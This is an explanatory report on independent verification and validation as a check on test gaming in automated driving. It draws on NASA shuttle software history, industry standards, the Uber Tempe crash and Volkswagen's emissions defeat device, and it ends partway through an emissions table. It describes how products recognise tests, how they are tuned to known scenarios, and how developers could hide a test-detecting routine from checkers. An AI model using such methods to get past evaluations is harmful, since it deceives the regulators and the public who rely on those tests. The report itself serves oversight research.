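# Independent verification and validation as a safeguard against gaming of safety tests in automated driving

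## What independent verification and validation is, and what it means to game a safety test

Independent verification and validation (IV&V) is the checking of a system by people who did not build it and do not answer to those who did. Engineers developed it for software whose failure could kill people or lose a mission, and NASA requires it for human spaceflight and other major projects. It entered the debate about car safety after Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test. Some engineers then asked whether a carmaker could do the same with a driving test, and proposed outside checking as a safeguard.

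An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions, which may include the streets of one city, a top speed and certain kinds of weather. Level 1 and 2 systems assist a human driver. Systems at Level 3 and above do the driving, although at Level 3 a person must be ready to take over. *Testing predictive automated driving systems* (Izquierdo Gonzalo, Salinas Maldonado and colleagues, 2022) describes the step to Level 4 as especially hard to test, because a Level 4 system must bring the car to a safe state without help from anyone inside. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Waymo ran robotaxis in ten US cities by early 2026.

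### Verification and validation

Verification checks that a system meets its stated requirements. Validation checks that it does what its users and the public need, including where the requirements are wrong or incomplete. NASA's *IV&V Overview* summarizes verification as "Are we building the product right?" and validation as "Are we building the right product?"

A fatal crash illustrates the difference. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, tracked her until the crash and reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. But it classified her by turns as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the class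 changed, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it predicted that she would stay still or move along her lane. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds before impact, another rule applied, which barred maximum braking if it could only soften a crash and not prevent one.

Much of this happened because the software worked as its engineers had designed it. It assigned no explicit goal, such as reaching the other side, to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and Fortune (2019) quoted the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". A verifier who compared the software with these design rules would have found that it followed them, although the wrong classifications might have failed a requirement on recognising people. A validator would have asked whether a car on city streets can cope with people who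 cross where they should not, and this one could not do so reliably. The design was one of several causes. The NTSB found that the experimental vehicle's operator, who had been looking down while her phone streamed a television show, would probably have had time to react if she had been attentive.

Practitioners often treat verification and validation as a single effort to make sure that software works as required, as the National Research Council noted in *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993). The distinction still matters for safety tests, because a test puts a requirement in concrete form, which a product can meet to the letter and still perform worse on the road. NASA's *Software Independent Verification and Validation* partly addresses this problem by advising checkers to ask whether the software will do what it is supposed to do, whether it will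 refrain from what it is not supposed to do, and how it will respond under adverse conditions.

### Three kinds of independence

NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022) reserves the term IV&V for work by an organisation that is "technically, managerially, and financially independent of the development organization". Each kind of independence blocks a different way a check can go wrong.

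Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem, which guards against shared blind spots. The National Research Council's committee extended the idea to tools, recommending that checkers use their own where they can and test any they borrow, because a shared tool can hide the same error from both teams. If a carmaker's simulator contained only pedestrians who use crosswalks, a checker who borrowed it could not use it to test how the car responds to people crossing elsewhere.

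Managerial independence means that the checkers belong to a separate organisation and decide what to examine, by which methods and when. This stops a developer from steering the checks away from a weakness. It also stops the developer from suppressing a bad result, since NASA gives the development organisation no right to approve what the checkers report to programme management.

Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls the budget for verification and validation. Otherwise, managers of a late project can divert the checkers' money, or hint that they might. The checkers do not need to control the budget, as long as enough money is available for them to finish their work.

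The National Research Council described four IV&V arrangements with different degrees of independence. Classical IV&V has all three kinds of independence. For its Trident submarine programme, for example, the US Navy had one laboratory develop software and a separate laboratory check it. In modified IV&V, different companies build and check the software, but the same managing organisation directs and funds both. Internal IV&V keeps the checkers inside the developer's company under a different line of management, so they share its culture and commercial pressures. In embedded IV&V, the checkers work beside the developers, with the same checklists and the same boss, and the committee thought this could barely count as independent.

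Air Force officials told the committee that the farther a checking team was from the daily work, the longer its findings took to reach the people who could use them. Checking teams also cannot examine everything. According to NASA's *IV&V Surveillance*, developers outnumber checkers by orders of magnitude, so the checkers rank the parts of the software by risk and concentrate on the riskiest.

### What IV&V is not

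In-house testing is the practice most similar to IV&V, and every serious developer does it. Its weakness is that the testers are reviewing a product that is in some sense their own. NASA holds that development teams cannot be completely objective about their own work, and that adding people to the team does not solve this.

A one-off certification test, such as a crash test, follows a fixed procedure on a finished or nearly finished product. IV&V starts with the requirements and continues through design, code and testing, so a checker can object to a bad requirement before anyone builds a car to meet it.

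An audit is a systematic, documented examination of whether a product or process meets set criteria. A company may audit itself. An auditor can confirm that a carmaker ran every test on the list and kept every record without considering whether the list contained the right tests.

A safety case is a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to Liu and colleagues, the standard UL 4600 provides methods for assessing an automated vehicle's safety case. A developer can write a safety case without outside involvement, but an IV&V team may examine the argument or supply some of the evidence.

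### Type approval and self-certification

The European Union and Japan use type approval, which means an authority must approve a vehicle model before anyone may sell it. Their regulators draw on rules that governments negotiate at the United Nations, where a working party has proposed three pillars for judging automated driving: an audit that includes simulation, physical tests on a closed track, and a test drive on public roads. Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues recount that two manufacturers were able to sell the first Level 3 systems after Japan and Germany adopted the UN rules on automated lane keeping.

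The United States uses self-certification, in which the maker declares that a vehicle meets the rules, subject to later enforcement. In its report on the Tempe crash, the NTSB noted that the country had no federal safety standards or assessment protocols for automated driving systems. Developers could voluntarily send the federal road-safety regulator a safety self-assessment. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2026 that there was still no systematic testing programme for automated vehicles based on third-party evaluation.

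### Four forms of test gaming

Test gaming is getting a better test result without the real performance that the result is supposed to show. It takes four main forms.

In **test recognition**, the product detects a test in progress and behaves differently. *Facets of Software Doping* (2018) explains that Volkswagen's exhaust cleaning worked as expected only in or very close to laboratory test conditions. The legal term for a design element that weakens emission controls in normal driving is a defeat device. The trick depended on regulators' use of "a single, precisely defined test setup" (*Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight*, 2023). An automated car might recognize a test by the layout of a proving ground or the look of a crash-test dummy.

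Computer scientists describe such software as "doped", and the difficulty of defining the term precisely shows why a fixed test misses it. One simple definition compares a program's outputs only across equivalent inputs from a standard set. The Volkswagen software satisfies that definition, because it misbehaves only outside the set. Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns (2019), in *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore use a stricter property, robust cleanness. It rests on a contract that fixes the standard inputs, a way of measuring distance between inputs (d_in) and between outputs (d_out), and two tolerances (κ_in and κ_out). In simplified form, for any standard input i and any other input i′ whose outputs are o and o′:

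if d_in(i, i′) ≤ κ_in, then d_out(o, o′) ≤ κ_out.

For a diesel car, i is the speed profile of the official test, i′ is a slightly different drive, and d_out is the difference in nitrogen oxide emissions between them. A car that is clean on the test cycle but dirty a few kilometres per hour away from it breaks the contract. The contract doesn't cover drives that differ from the cycle by more than κ_in, so whether a car passes depends heavily on who sets κ_in and how large they make it.

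**Tuning to the test.** Developers fit the product to known test conditions, and it performs worse outside them, which engineers also call overfitting. Unlike in test recognition, the product does not detect the test. An emergency braking system would be tuned in this way if its developers had refined it against a dummy that always crosses at the same angle and speed. Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues consider every test method open to tuning when the conditions are known beforehand. They consider closed-track tests more prone to it than open-road driving, because track scenarios vary little and repeat exactly. The distinction between tuning and test recognition is not always clear. Biewer and colleagues point out that a ban on simply switching off exhaust cleaning does not cover software that changes its behaviour gradually but, in effect, drastically.

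**Choosing easy conditions.** A maker can run honest trials where the product does well and present the results as if they held everywhere. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, reports in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* that automatic braking for pedestrians reduces pedestrian crashes by 27 per cent overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads. Most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night, so a maker that reported only daylight trials could mislead even if every result was accurate. The IIHS itself once rated these systems only in daylight, though this was a limit of its test and not a trick by the makers. It later put eight small SUVs through the same evaluation in full darkness, as reported in its *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark*, and its ratings now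 emphasise performance at night. Restricting the test conditions is legitimate if the same restriction applies in service. Uber, for example, did not test in heavy rain or snow, which would be acceptable for a robotaxi that did not operate in that weather.

**Falsifying records** means misreporting how a test went or reporting one that never took place. A maker might enter the figures from one collision test in the report of another, or leave out failed runs. The Japanese carmaker Daihatsu admitted in 2023 to false entries in safety-test records. This form of gaming doesn't involve the car's behaviour, so watching the car on the road may not reveal it. Someone has to repeat the test or compare the report with the raw data.

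Falsification is deliberate by definition, so clerical errors are not included. Test recognition is deliberate when an engineer programs the system to behave differently under test. Tuning and easy conditions can come about without any intent to mislead. Automated driving systems rely heavily on deep learning, in which a neural network learns its behaviour from examples. If developers include the published test scenarios in those examples, or keep whichever version scores best on them, the system will become good at those scenarios in particular, though the developers may sincerely believe they have made it safer. A network might even learn to respond to a foam dummy differently from a person, which would be test recognition that nobody programmed. A team may also test in easy conditions out of habit, for example by day in a dry city because that is where and when its staff work.

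It can be hard to tell from outside whether a car's safety system was tuned to a test. In January 2025 the IIHS published tests of three 2023 models, run at 25 miles per hour with a dummy crossing the track under different lighting and in different clothing. Zino's *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* reports that the Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84 per cent of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88 per cent, while the Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one. The Honda and the Mazda did not slow at all when the dummy wore reflective clothing. Tuning to an ordinary dummy would produce results like these, but so would a failure to consider reflective clothing.

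### Honest mistakes and intended ones

IV&V was created to catch honest mistakes. The National Research Council's committee valued a fresh viewpoint because it exposes subtle errors in requirements, design and code that the developer's own testing misses. The process is designed for developers who want to find their errors. Checkers work largely from documents that the developer provides, and they send their findings back to the developer for repair. If the developer introduced a fault deliberately, the documents may not mention it, and any findings go to the people responsible for it.

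Biewer and colleagues contrast doped software with bugs. A bug is usually a small coding error, and the manufacturer has every reason to find it before production. Doped software can occupy a considerable part of the program and does what the manufacturer intends, so finding it falls to outsiders who have the finished product but usually no access to the code. Biewer and colleagues conclude that classical verification and testing techniques cannot uncover it. That conclusion is about techniques, and it applies less clearly to what an independent team with access to the code might find. The field does already consider deliberate wrongdoing. NASA defines software assurance as confidence that software is free from vulnerabilities, including those "intentionally designed into the software". The question is how far independent verification and validation, which engineers devised to catch honest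 mistakes, also catches gaming.

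## How spaceflight, aviation, rail and nuclear power use independent checking

Spaceflight has the best-documented record of independent software checking. A NASA practice sheet lists the Apollo launch vehicles among the programmes that used IV&V, but the agency's present programme grew out of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. In its early years, the managers who paid for the checking wanted to stop it, and several outside bodies examined their reasons.

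### From Challenger to a permanent programme

Software played no part in the Challenger accident, which was caused by a failed seal in a booster rocket. But the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission investigating the accident, added a warning about software to its report. NASA managers had suggested cutting back expensive software tests because they thought them unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history. Feynman objected that a small change to one part of a program can cause errors in another.

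The commission also called for an outside audit of NASA's risk management, which the National Research Council carried out. In January 1988 the auditors reported that IBM, which wrote the shuttle's main flight software, also did the checks that were meant to be independent. IBM's checkers were a separate group from its programmers, but both groups worked under the same contract and their managers reported to the same supervisor. A committee of the House of Representatives pressed NASA to change this. In May 1988 NASA extended its contract with an outside company, Intermetrics, which put 40 people on the job at a cost of about $4 million a year.

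Congress's audit office then reported that NASA had implemented six of Intermetrics's 219 recommendations (GAO, 1991). NASA ruled that 133 were invalid or required no change to the software, deferred 29 as minor, and had yet to finish analysing or reviewing the other 51. Shuttle officials concluded that the checking added little and planned to stop paying for it. The figures don't show whether they were right. Intermetrics agreed with NASA's handling of every recommendation, which suggests that many were minor. But it also depended on the shuttle programme for its contract, including other engineering work that officials liked and meant to continue.

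A new National Research Council committee reported on the question in July 1992, three months before the money was due to run out. By then NASA had cut the team from 40 people to 24 and the list of functions it covered from fifteen to six. The shuttle office had reasonable arguments for cutting further. Software had never caused a serious problem in flight, and according to IBM's records, its own checks caught about 98 per cent of errors before the first release of each version. The office thought the $3.2 million a year, roughly 3 per cent of what it spent on flight software, would do more good elsewhere.

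The committee replied that Intermetrics and its subcontractor had written or prompted 37 error reports since 1988, of which 12 described errors that could have destroyed a shuttle or killed its crew. Four of the 12 concerned how the main software worked with the backup software, which a different company, Rockwell, had written. One of those errors could have shut down all the main engines. Each developer's checks concentrated on its own software, so they could miss faults in how the two programs worked together. Each of the last two updates had also changed about 5 per cent of the code, so the software was less settled than the shuttle office had implied. NASA accepted the committee's advice and made IV&V a permanent part of the shuttle programme.

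### The Endeavour error

In May 1992, while the committee was at work, the crew of the shuttle Endeavour nearly had to abandon a mission to repair a satellite because of a software error. The routine that calculated engine firings for the rendezvous repeated its calculation until the answer settled within set limits. It stored the shuttle's position and velocity in double precision but the limits in single precision, which has fewer digits, and this mismatch kept the answer from settling. The crew continued only after ground controllers sent up a suitable value.

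An IBM engineer said afterwards that the software had passed all its preflight tests because IBM had coded it properly. The National Research Council noted that the requirements specified the precision of these variables. The software therefore passed verification, but the requirement itself was wrong, which is the kind of error validation is meant to catch.

Intermetrics had come close to finding the error. After an earlier precision problem, it built a tool that found more than 3,400 places where the main software mixed the two kinds of number. To save money, the programme then limited the detailed analysis to safety-critical functions, which excluded the rendezvous routine. The committee thought that Intermetrics "may well have discovered" the error if it had been allowed to continue. The committee made that judgement in hindsight, and any budget has limits, but here the programme whose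 software was being checked set the limit.

The committee found that the checkers had good technical independence but little managerial or financial independence. A board within the shuttle programme decided which functions they could investigate, and the programme paid them. Their technical independence was also incomplete. Intermetrics, the checker, supplied the compiler that turned the programmers' code into instructions for the shuttle's computers. It was therefore reviewing its own product when it checked the compiler, although it did report errors there.

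The committee recommended moving responsibility for IV&V outside the shuttle programme, as the GAO had two years earlier. *Space Shuttle* (1991), the GAO's summary page for its report, lists that recommendation as implemented and cites requirements that NASA published in November 1991. But in 1993 the committee found that the checkers still took their budget and direction from the programme, so the published requirements were not good evidence of independence in practice.

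The scope of checking mattered as much as its independence. *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter of the same 1993 National Academies report, distinguishes comprehensive checking of every function, focused checking of the most critical functions, and limited checking, or cursory monitoring. The committee held that the consequences of a missed error should determine the scope. It observed that tight deadlines and budgets lead managers to reduce checking, even though a tight deadline is a reason to do more.

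NASA opened a dedicated IV&V facility in Fairmont, West Virginia, in 1993. A central NASA directorate now funds it, although individual projects may also buy its services. This protects the checkers from project managers but not from agency-wide cuts. The White House's 2026 budget request would have cut the facility's funding from $43.3 million to $13.8 million, according to *NASA IV&V in Fairmont faces drastic funding cut* (Beard, 2025). *Trump considering cuts to NASA IV&V center in Fairmont* (Fernandez) traced the proposal to a plan to consolidate NASA's technical oversight. In May 2026 a NASA centre director announced in a memo that the agency would bring core technical jobs into the civil service (reproduced in NASA Watch's *NASA Wallops/ NASA IV&V*, 2026). The facility swore in 51 new employees that August, according to NASA's *For West Virginia Engineer, Home Is Where the Heart Is*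 (2026).

### The work in order

NASA requires IV&V for human spaceflight, for projects that cost more than $1 billion over their lifetime or carry significant radioactive material, and for some cheaper projects with high priority and little tolerance of failure. If the IV&V budget cannot cover a project that qualifies, the project must pay for the work itself or obtain a formal waiver. IV&V should start no later than the review of the system's requirements.

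NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) describes how independent checkers first rank risks, considering how much harm a failure would do and how likely a fault is. They record their choices in a plan, which also states what confidential material they may see. They negotiate this plan with the project, and a safety official has to agree to it. As they learn more, they shift effort towards the functions that look most dangerous.

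The checkers then check whether the concept rests on false assumptions and whether software reused from an earlier mission suits the new one. Next, they read the requirements as a set, because each requirement may be sensible by itself while the set leaves a hazard uncovered. Easterbrook, a researcher at the Fairmont facility, contrasts this work with quality assurance, whose staff make sure that developers apply the right standards and procedures.

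Checkers trace every requirement to the part of the design that meets it, to find functions that the designers forgot, and trace every part back to a requirement, to find functions that nobody asked for. They repeat this on the code, with the help of tools that search it for known kinds of flaw.

Checkers also review the developer's test plans to see whether the tests include extreme, rare and invalid inputs and whether any simulator is accurate enough for the purpose. They run their own tests for each software requirement linked to a hazard. Simulator accuracy matters for automated driving, which relies heavily on simulators. Arthur and Nance (2000), in *Verification and Validation Without Independence*, reported a perception that the simulation community made little use of IV&V and showed little concern about it.

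After launch, checkers study faults that appear in service and assess proposed changes, since a correction in one place can cause trouble in another.

### Who can overrule a finding

NASA's checkers send their findings to the project's managers, engineers and software assurance staff. They track each issue until they or the project close it, and the NASA standard requires them to make sure the project deals with the defects they report. The buyer, usually NASA itself, decides how much software risk to accept, so the checkers can require the project to respond to a defect but not to fix it.

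In the shuttle programme, a control board that included the checkers had the last word on software changes and could issue a waiver, which accepted a known error as a tolerable risk. Intermetrics found seven errors of the most severe class in the software for aborted flights. It wrote an error report on one, and the programme issued waivers for the other six. A waiver can be sensible when an error would occur only after an extremely unlikely chain of events, because every correction risks introducing new errors. An Intermetrics director told the GAO that the company could have appealed to NASA headquarters if it was dissatisfied, but the National Research Council's committee believed that it had no higher authority to turn to.

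NASA sometimes lets a developer hire the independent checker. The agency is concerned that it then has no contract with the checker, and it may send a surveillance team to confirm that the analysis is taking place and that findings reach the right people. The developer may still control the team's access to the checker.

### Independence in other industries

NASA's framework descends from IEEE 1012, a verification and validation standard published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The standard grades systems by the consequences of failure and requires more work at higher grades. It describes the four forms of IV&V that the National Research Council listed and also an "integrated" form, in which a team with its own management and budget works beside the developers, giving up some technical independence for faster feedback.

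**Aviation.** Most developers of aircraft software follow DO-178C, a standard that regulators accept as a basis for certification. Its highest level, Level A, applies to software whose failure could be catastrophic and has 71 objectives, 30 of which require independence. Level C, for software whose failure would have less severe consequences, requires it for 5 of 62. For verification, independence means that someone other than the item's author checks it. That person may be a colleague in the same company, so the rule guards against an individual's blind spots much better than against a company that wants to hide something.

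DO-178C is more demanding about testing. *Regulating the safety of autonomous vehicles using artificial intelligence* (Kemp, 2018) describes the approach in the previous edition of the standard. Engineers derive tests from the written requirements and then measure which parts of the code those tests exercise. At Level A, they must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if software permits reverse thrust only when the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever, three tests are enough: one with both conditions true and two with only one true. A decision with *n* independent conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, while testing every combination would take 2^*n*. With ten conditions, that is 11 tests instead of 1,024. The method also tends to expose code that no requirement explains, because tests derived from the requirements never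 reach it.

UK rail networks generally require a proof of safety, underwritten by an independent body, before a regulator accepts a new train. Kemp reports that producing this document for a train's electrical and electronic systems can cost millions of pounds and take more than a year. The European standard for railway software, EN 50128, requires an assessor independent of the supplier, unless the safety authority agrees that the supplier or customer may employ the assessor.

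IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in many industries, and the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 derives from it. It has four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the most demanding, and the assessor must be more independent of the developer at higher levels. Level 1 requires only an independent person, level 2 an independent person or department, level 3 an independent department or organisation, and level 4 an independent organisation. Where there are two options, the stricter one applies if the design is novel or complex, or if the developer lacks experience with similar designs. An automated driving system would meet at least two of those conditions.

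**Nuclear power.** The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission endorses the IEEE 1012 standard for reactor safety system software and expects an organisation separate from development and project management to oversee the checking. In the UK, the Office for Nuclear Regulation assesses the operator's safety case before a plant may start and inspects the plant once it is running. It also expects a team independent of the supplier to examine the finished software of computer-based safety systems.

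| Setting | Who checks | Who usually pays | What the checker sees | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle software, 1988–1993 | Intermetrics and a subcontractor | The shuttle programme | Requirements, code and tests for selected functions | The programme's software control board |
| NASA projects today | The IV&V facility | A central NASA directorate | Requirements, design, code and tests for the riskiest functions | NASA as buyer, through the project |
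| Aircraft software under DO-178C | Someone other than the author, often a colleague | The maker | Requirements, design, code and tests | The aviation regulator |
| UK rail | An independent body | The supplier or operator | The proof of safety and its supporting documents | The regulator |
| IEC 61508 | An independent person, department or organisation | Not specified | All relevant people, information and equipment | The assessor recommends acceptance or rejection |
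| US reactor safety software | A group separate from development and project management | The plant owner or its supplier | Requirements, design, code and tests | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission |

In every row of the table, the checker can examine how the system was built and doesn't rely only on testing the finished product. Kemp contrasts this with European type approval for cars, in which authorities test a dozen or more pre-production vehicles. He argues that this suits mechanical parts, but that testing software can reveal errors without proving there are none, which computer scientists have known since the 1960s. He doubts that the rail method would transfer cheaply to automated cars, because he considers a train several orders of magnitude simpler.

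### What studies have measured

With funding from NASA's Langley Research Center, researchers at Virginia Tech ran the closest thing to a controlled experiment on IV&V. In *Reducing the Mean Time to Remove Faults Through Early Fault Detection* (1996), two groups built a system from the same requirements, and only one group had an IV&V team. The researchers recorded the faults each group found and removed in every phase. The group with IV&V found its faults earlier and on average took less time to remove them. A later report, *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998), found that this group's finished system was also more robust. *Evaluating the effectiveness of independent verification and validation* (Arthur, Gröner and colleagues, 1999) presented the work to a wider audience as an evaluation of the US Army's approach to IV&V.

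Both groups worked on the same task at the same time, which is a strength of the design. But each condition had only one group, so a difference in skill between the two groups could have produced the same result.

An earlier NASA study, *A practical experience with independent verification and validation*, found that IV&V helped neither the process nor the product on measures such as productivity, reliability and maintainability. The agency's Software Engineering Laboratory had applied IV&V to two medium-sized flight dynamics projects and compared them with two similar past projects. Four projects are a small sample, and in a comparison with past work, other changes can be mistaken for the effect of IV&V. The subtitle of *Methodology Evaluation*, a presentation by Page from the same laboratory, limits its findings to "one class of application". The two results are compatible if IV&V helps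 mainly where developers' own checks are weak or the system is especially complex, but neither study was large enough to establish that.

Four years of independent checking of critical shuttle software, at $3.2–4 million a year, cost roughly $13–16 million, or a little over $1 million for each of the 12 most severe errors found. NASA put the cost of a replacement shuttle at about $2 billion. Counting only that cost, IV&V at $3.2 million a year would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of losing a shuttle by 0.16 percentage points, or about 1 in 625. Nobody could verify that it did. The committee considered it impossible to estimate the risk of software accidents accurately, and shuttle officials believed that their own processes would have caught any important error that Intermetrics reported. Defects are also hard to count. Zelkowitz and Rus (2004) studied 22 releases of the shuttle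 software and found that some traditional measures of defect detection and repair do not apply to software with so many successive versions.

Estimates of the return on investment depend even more on assumptions. NASA once claimed a benefit of $1.6 billion from its IV&V spending in 2006. *Rocket science and big money*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that NASA got this figure by multiplying $19 million in spending by a return of 83 to 1. The ratio rested on the assumption that errors cost much more to fix later in a project.

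NASA's *ROI Example* makes the effect of that assumption easy to see. Its hypothetical software has 100 bugs. The developer finds 75, and independent testers find 15 of the remaining 25 before the software enters service. A bug costs $1,000 to fix during testing and $10,000 in operation, so the saving, before paying the testers, is:

15 × ($10,000 − $1,000) = $135,000.

If a late repair cost only four times as much as an early one, the saving would be 15 × $3,000 = $45,000, a third as large for the same testing. Other published estimates of the return range from 1.5 to 12, and analysts do not agree on how to calculate it.

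Audits check whether organisations apply IV&V where their own rules call for it. GAO's *Space Station* (1992) reported that NASA was about to start developing critical space station software without having arranged IV&V for it. The NASA inspector general's *Independent Verification and Validation of Software* (2003) found that the Fairmont facility had no complete list of the projects that might need IV&V. Staff there had been searching NASA's websites and telephoning its centres to find them. NASA's IV&V rules also did not bind the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds many of the agency's robotic spacecraft, because NASA had left them out of the laboratory's contract.

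One project on the space station, a $72 million facility for experiments on fluids and combustion, had not been assessed until the auditors asked about it. Its managers then concluded that it needed IV&V. NASA agreed to correct the contract and accepted the intent of the auditors' recommendations. A later report, NASA OIG's *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program*, describes how the Office of the Chief Engineer selects projects each year based on the likelihood and consequences of failure. The 2003 audit showed that managers can overlook projects a policy should cover even when the policy has existed for years. It did not measure how well IV&V finds errors.

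### Developers who want to mislead the checker

Nearly all of this evidence concerns mistakes that the developers would have been glad to correct. NASA bought the shuttle software and flew its own astronauts with it. The National Research Council's committee believed that the contractors wanted to produce the best software possible, and found them willing to discuss any part of their process that was not proprietary. But a carmaker facing a regulator's test can profit from a good result even if the car does worse on the road.

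In the shuttle record, the exception for proprietary information comes closest to concealment. In the same National Academies report, the committee mentioned a perception, "which may or may not be correct", that contractors could use this exception to withhold vital information from their overseers.

Some of the techniques might still expose deliberate cheating. NASA's checkers look for code that performs functions no requirement calls for, which would include an undocumented routine for recognising a test track. Aviation's coverage analysis could flag the same routine as code that the tests never ran. Both techniques need the real source code, and they work best on software that people wrote as separate functions. A neural network stores what it has learned in many numerical weights, and a checker cannot trace an individual weight back to a requirement.

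NASA's openness could also help a dishonest developer. Its checkers negotiate their plan with the project and examine only the riskiest parts, so the developer knows where they will look and could put the cheating routine elsewhere. The 2023 framework covers adversaries, but it focuses on attackers who try to break into a mission's systems, and it treats the developer as a partner in keeping them out.

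The Virginia Tech experiments did not address this problem either, since they compared how ordinary development faults were handled. An experiment on gaming would need a team that deliberately hides a test-recognising routine, and checkers who do not know whether one exists.

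## Volkswagen's emissions tests, Daihatsu's crash tests, and how each was found out

Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States from 2009 to 2015 with software that recognised the official emissions test. Daihatsu, Toyota's small-car subsidiary, altered cars for crash tests and falsified results. Both companies deliberately deceived the people who checked their cars, a situation that the experiments on IV&V left out. Their methods were different enough that a check that would have exposed one would have missed the other.

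The Volkswagen case is unusually well documented because the company accepted a detailed account of its conduct when it pleaded guilty. That account, the Justice Department's 2017 statement of facts, identifies the managers only by letters.

### The cost of cleaning diesel exhaust

Nitrogen oxides form when the heat of combustion makes nitrogen and oxygen from the air react. A diesel engine burns its fuel with surplus air, and the oxygen left over in the exhaust makes nitrogen oxides hard to remove. Volkswagen used two devices to remove them. A lean NOx trap stores the gases on a catalyst, which the engine has to clear regularly by running with extra fuel. A selective catalytic reduction system breaks the gases down by spraying a urea solution into the exhaust, so the car needs a second tank that someone has to refill.

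Both exhaust-cleaning devices had drawbacks for the maker or the driver. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers who later tested the cars on the road, described makers as balancing emissions against running costs, the price of the engine and warranty claims. In Audi's larger engines, a full dose of urea would have required either a bigger tank, leaving less boot space, or more frequent service visits. In Volkswagen's smaller engines, engineers suspected that the exhaust hardware broke down if full cleaning ran for too long.

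The American limit made these costs hard to avoid because it allowed only 0.043 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, while the European standard, Euro 5, allowed 0.18. Volkswagen badly wanted to sell diesel cars in the United States. In 2006 its engine developers concluded that they could not build one that met the new limit and attracted enough buyers, so they decided to cheat on the test.

### How the software recognised a test

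In the official US test, the car stands on rollers, called a dynamometer, and a driver follows a fixed, published schedule of speeds for about 18 kilometres while the laboratory collects the exhaust. Volkswagen's software compared the car's driving with the standard schedules. If the two matched, it selected what the engineers called "dyno mode", in which the exhaust cleaning worked well enough to pass. Otherwise it selected "street mode", which reduced the cleaning and let nitrogen oxides rise to as much as 35 times the limit.

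The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described the arrangement in a notice of violation in September 2015. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, Volkswagen told regulators that the cars had a second set of engine settings (a calibration) that it intended to run only during certification tests.

The idea came from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary that had already written similar software. In May 2006 a Volkswagen engineer warned colleagues that Audi's function was pure "cycle-beating" and that they could not use it in that form. Other engineers objected that autumn to the same line of management that wanted the cars on sale. In November the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand decided to keep the software and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

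In 2012, exhaust parts began to fail in customers' cars. The engineers suspected that some cars were staying in dyno mode on ordinary roads, which overworked the parts. They changed the software so that each car started in street mode and switched to dyno mode only when it detected a test. To make detection more reliable, they added a check on the steering wheel, which isn't turned during a test on rollers. A senior manager approved this in April 2013. Volkswagen put the new function into new cars and later added it to cars already on the road through software updates during maintenance.

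The software in Audi's 3.0-litre engines used a different method, injecting less urea in ordinary driving than under test. These cars would also have passed a fixed test on rollers.

### Why the official checks passed the cars

The United States relies on self-certification for car safety but not for emissions. No maker may sell a model until the EPA has issued a certificate of conformity. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) issues its own approval. Volkswagen therefore deceived regulators whose approval it needed before selling its cars.

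Volkswagen itself did much of the work behind the approval. It ran the tests, submitted the results and signed a statement that it had tested the cars in accordance with good engineering practice. It also had to describe and justify every design element that changed the exhaust cleaning in response to conditions such as speed or temperature. The EPA refuses the certificate if it finds that such an element is a defeat device. Volkswagen did not describe its software, so officials had no description of it to question.

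Regulators could also test cars themselves, but on the same published schedules. Later checks on cars with at least 50,000 miles on them also took place on a dynamometer. US rules required road measurements for heavy-duty vehicles but not for cars. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) pointed this out in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, more than a year before Volkswagen admitted to the software.

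### The West Virginia road study

Thompson and colleagues at West Virginia University did their study for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation. Scientists at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had found that diesel cars on certain European roads emitted on average four to seven times the permitted nitrogen oxides, and the ICCT wanted similar measurements in American driving conditions. The university proposed a budget of about $194,000 with several options, and received about $69,000.

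The team tested three diesel vehicles. Cars A and B had the same 2.0-litre engine, but A had a lean NOx trap and B used urea. Car C was much heavier, had a 3.0-litre engine and also used urea. The team rented A and C from separate agencies and obtained B from a private owner, so no manufacturer could have prepared them. A scan for engine faults found none.

The engineers measured each car's exhaust with a portable analyser while driving five routes: a Los Angeles motorway, the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a mountain road that climbed about 1,000 metres. They also ran cars A and B through the official cycle at CARB's certification laboratory. The table gives average nitrogen oxide emissions as a multiple of the US limit. On the mountain road, for example, car A averaged 1.505 grams per kilometre, 35 times the limit of 0.043.

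| Where measured | Car A (2.0 litres, NOx trap) | Car B (2.0 litres, urea) | Car C (3.0 litres, urea) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official cycle, CARB laboratory | 0.5 | 0.4 | Not tested |
| Los Angeles motorway | 14 | 8 | 1.1 |
| Central Los Angeles | 23 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Mountain road | 35 | 16 | 9.5 |
| Central San Diego | 34 | 16 | Not tested |
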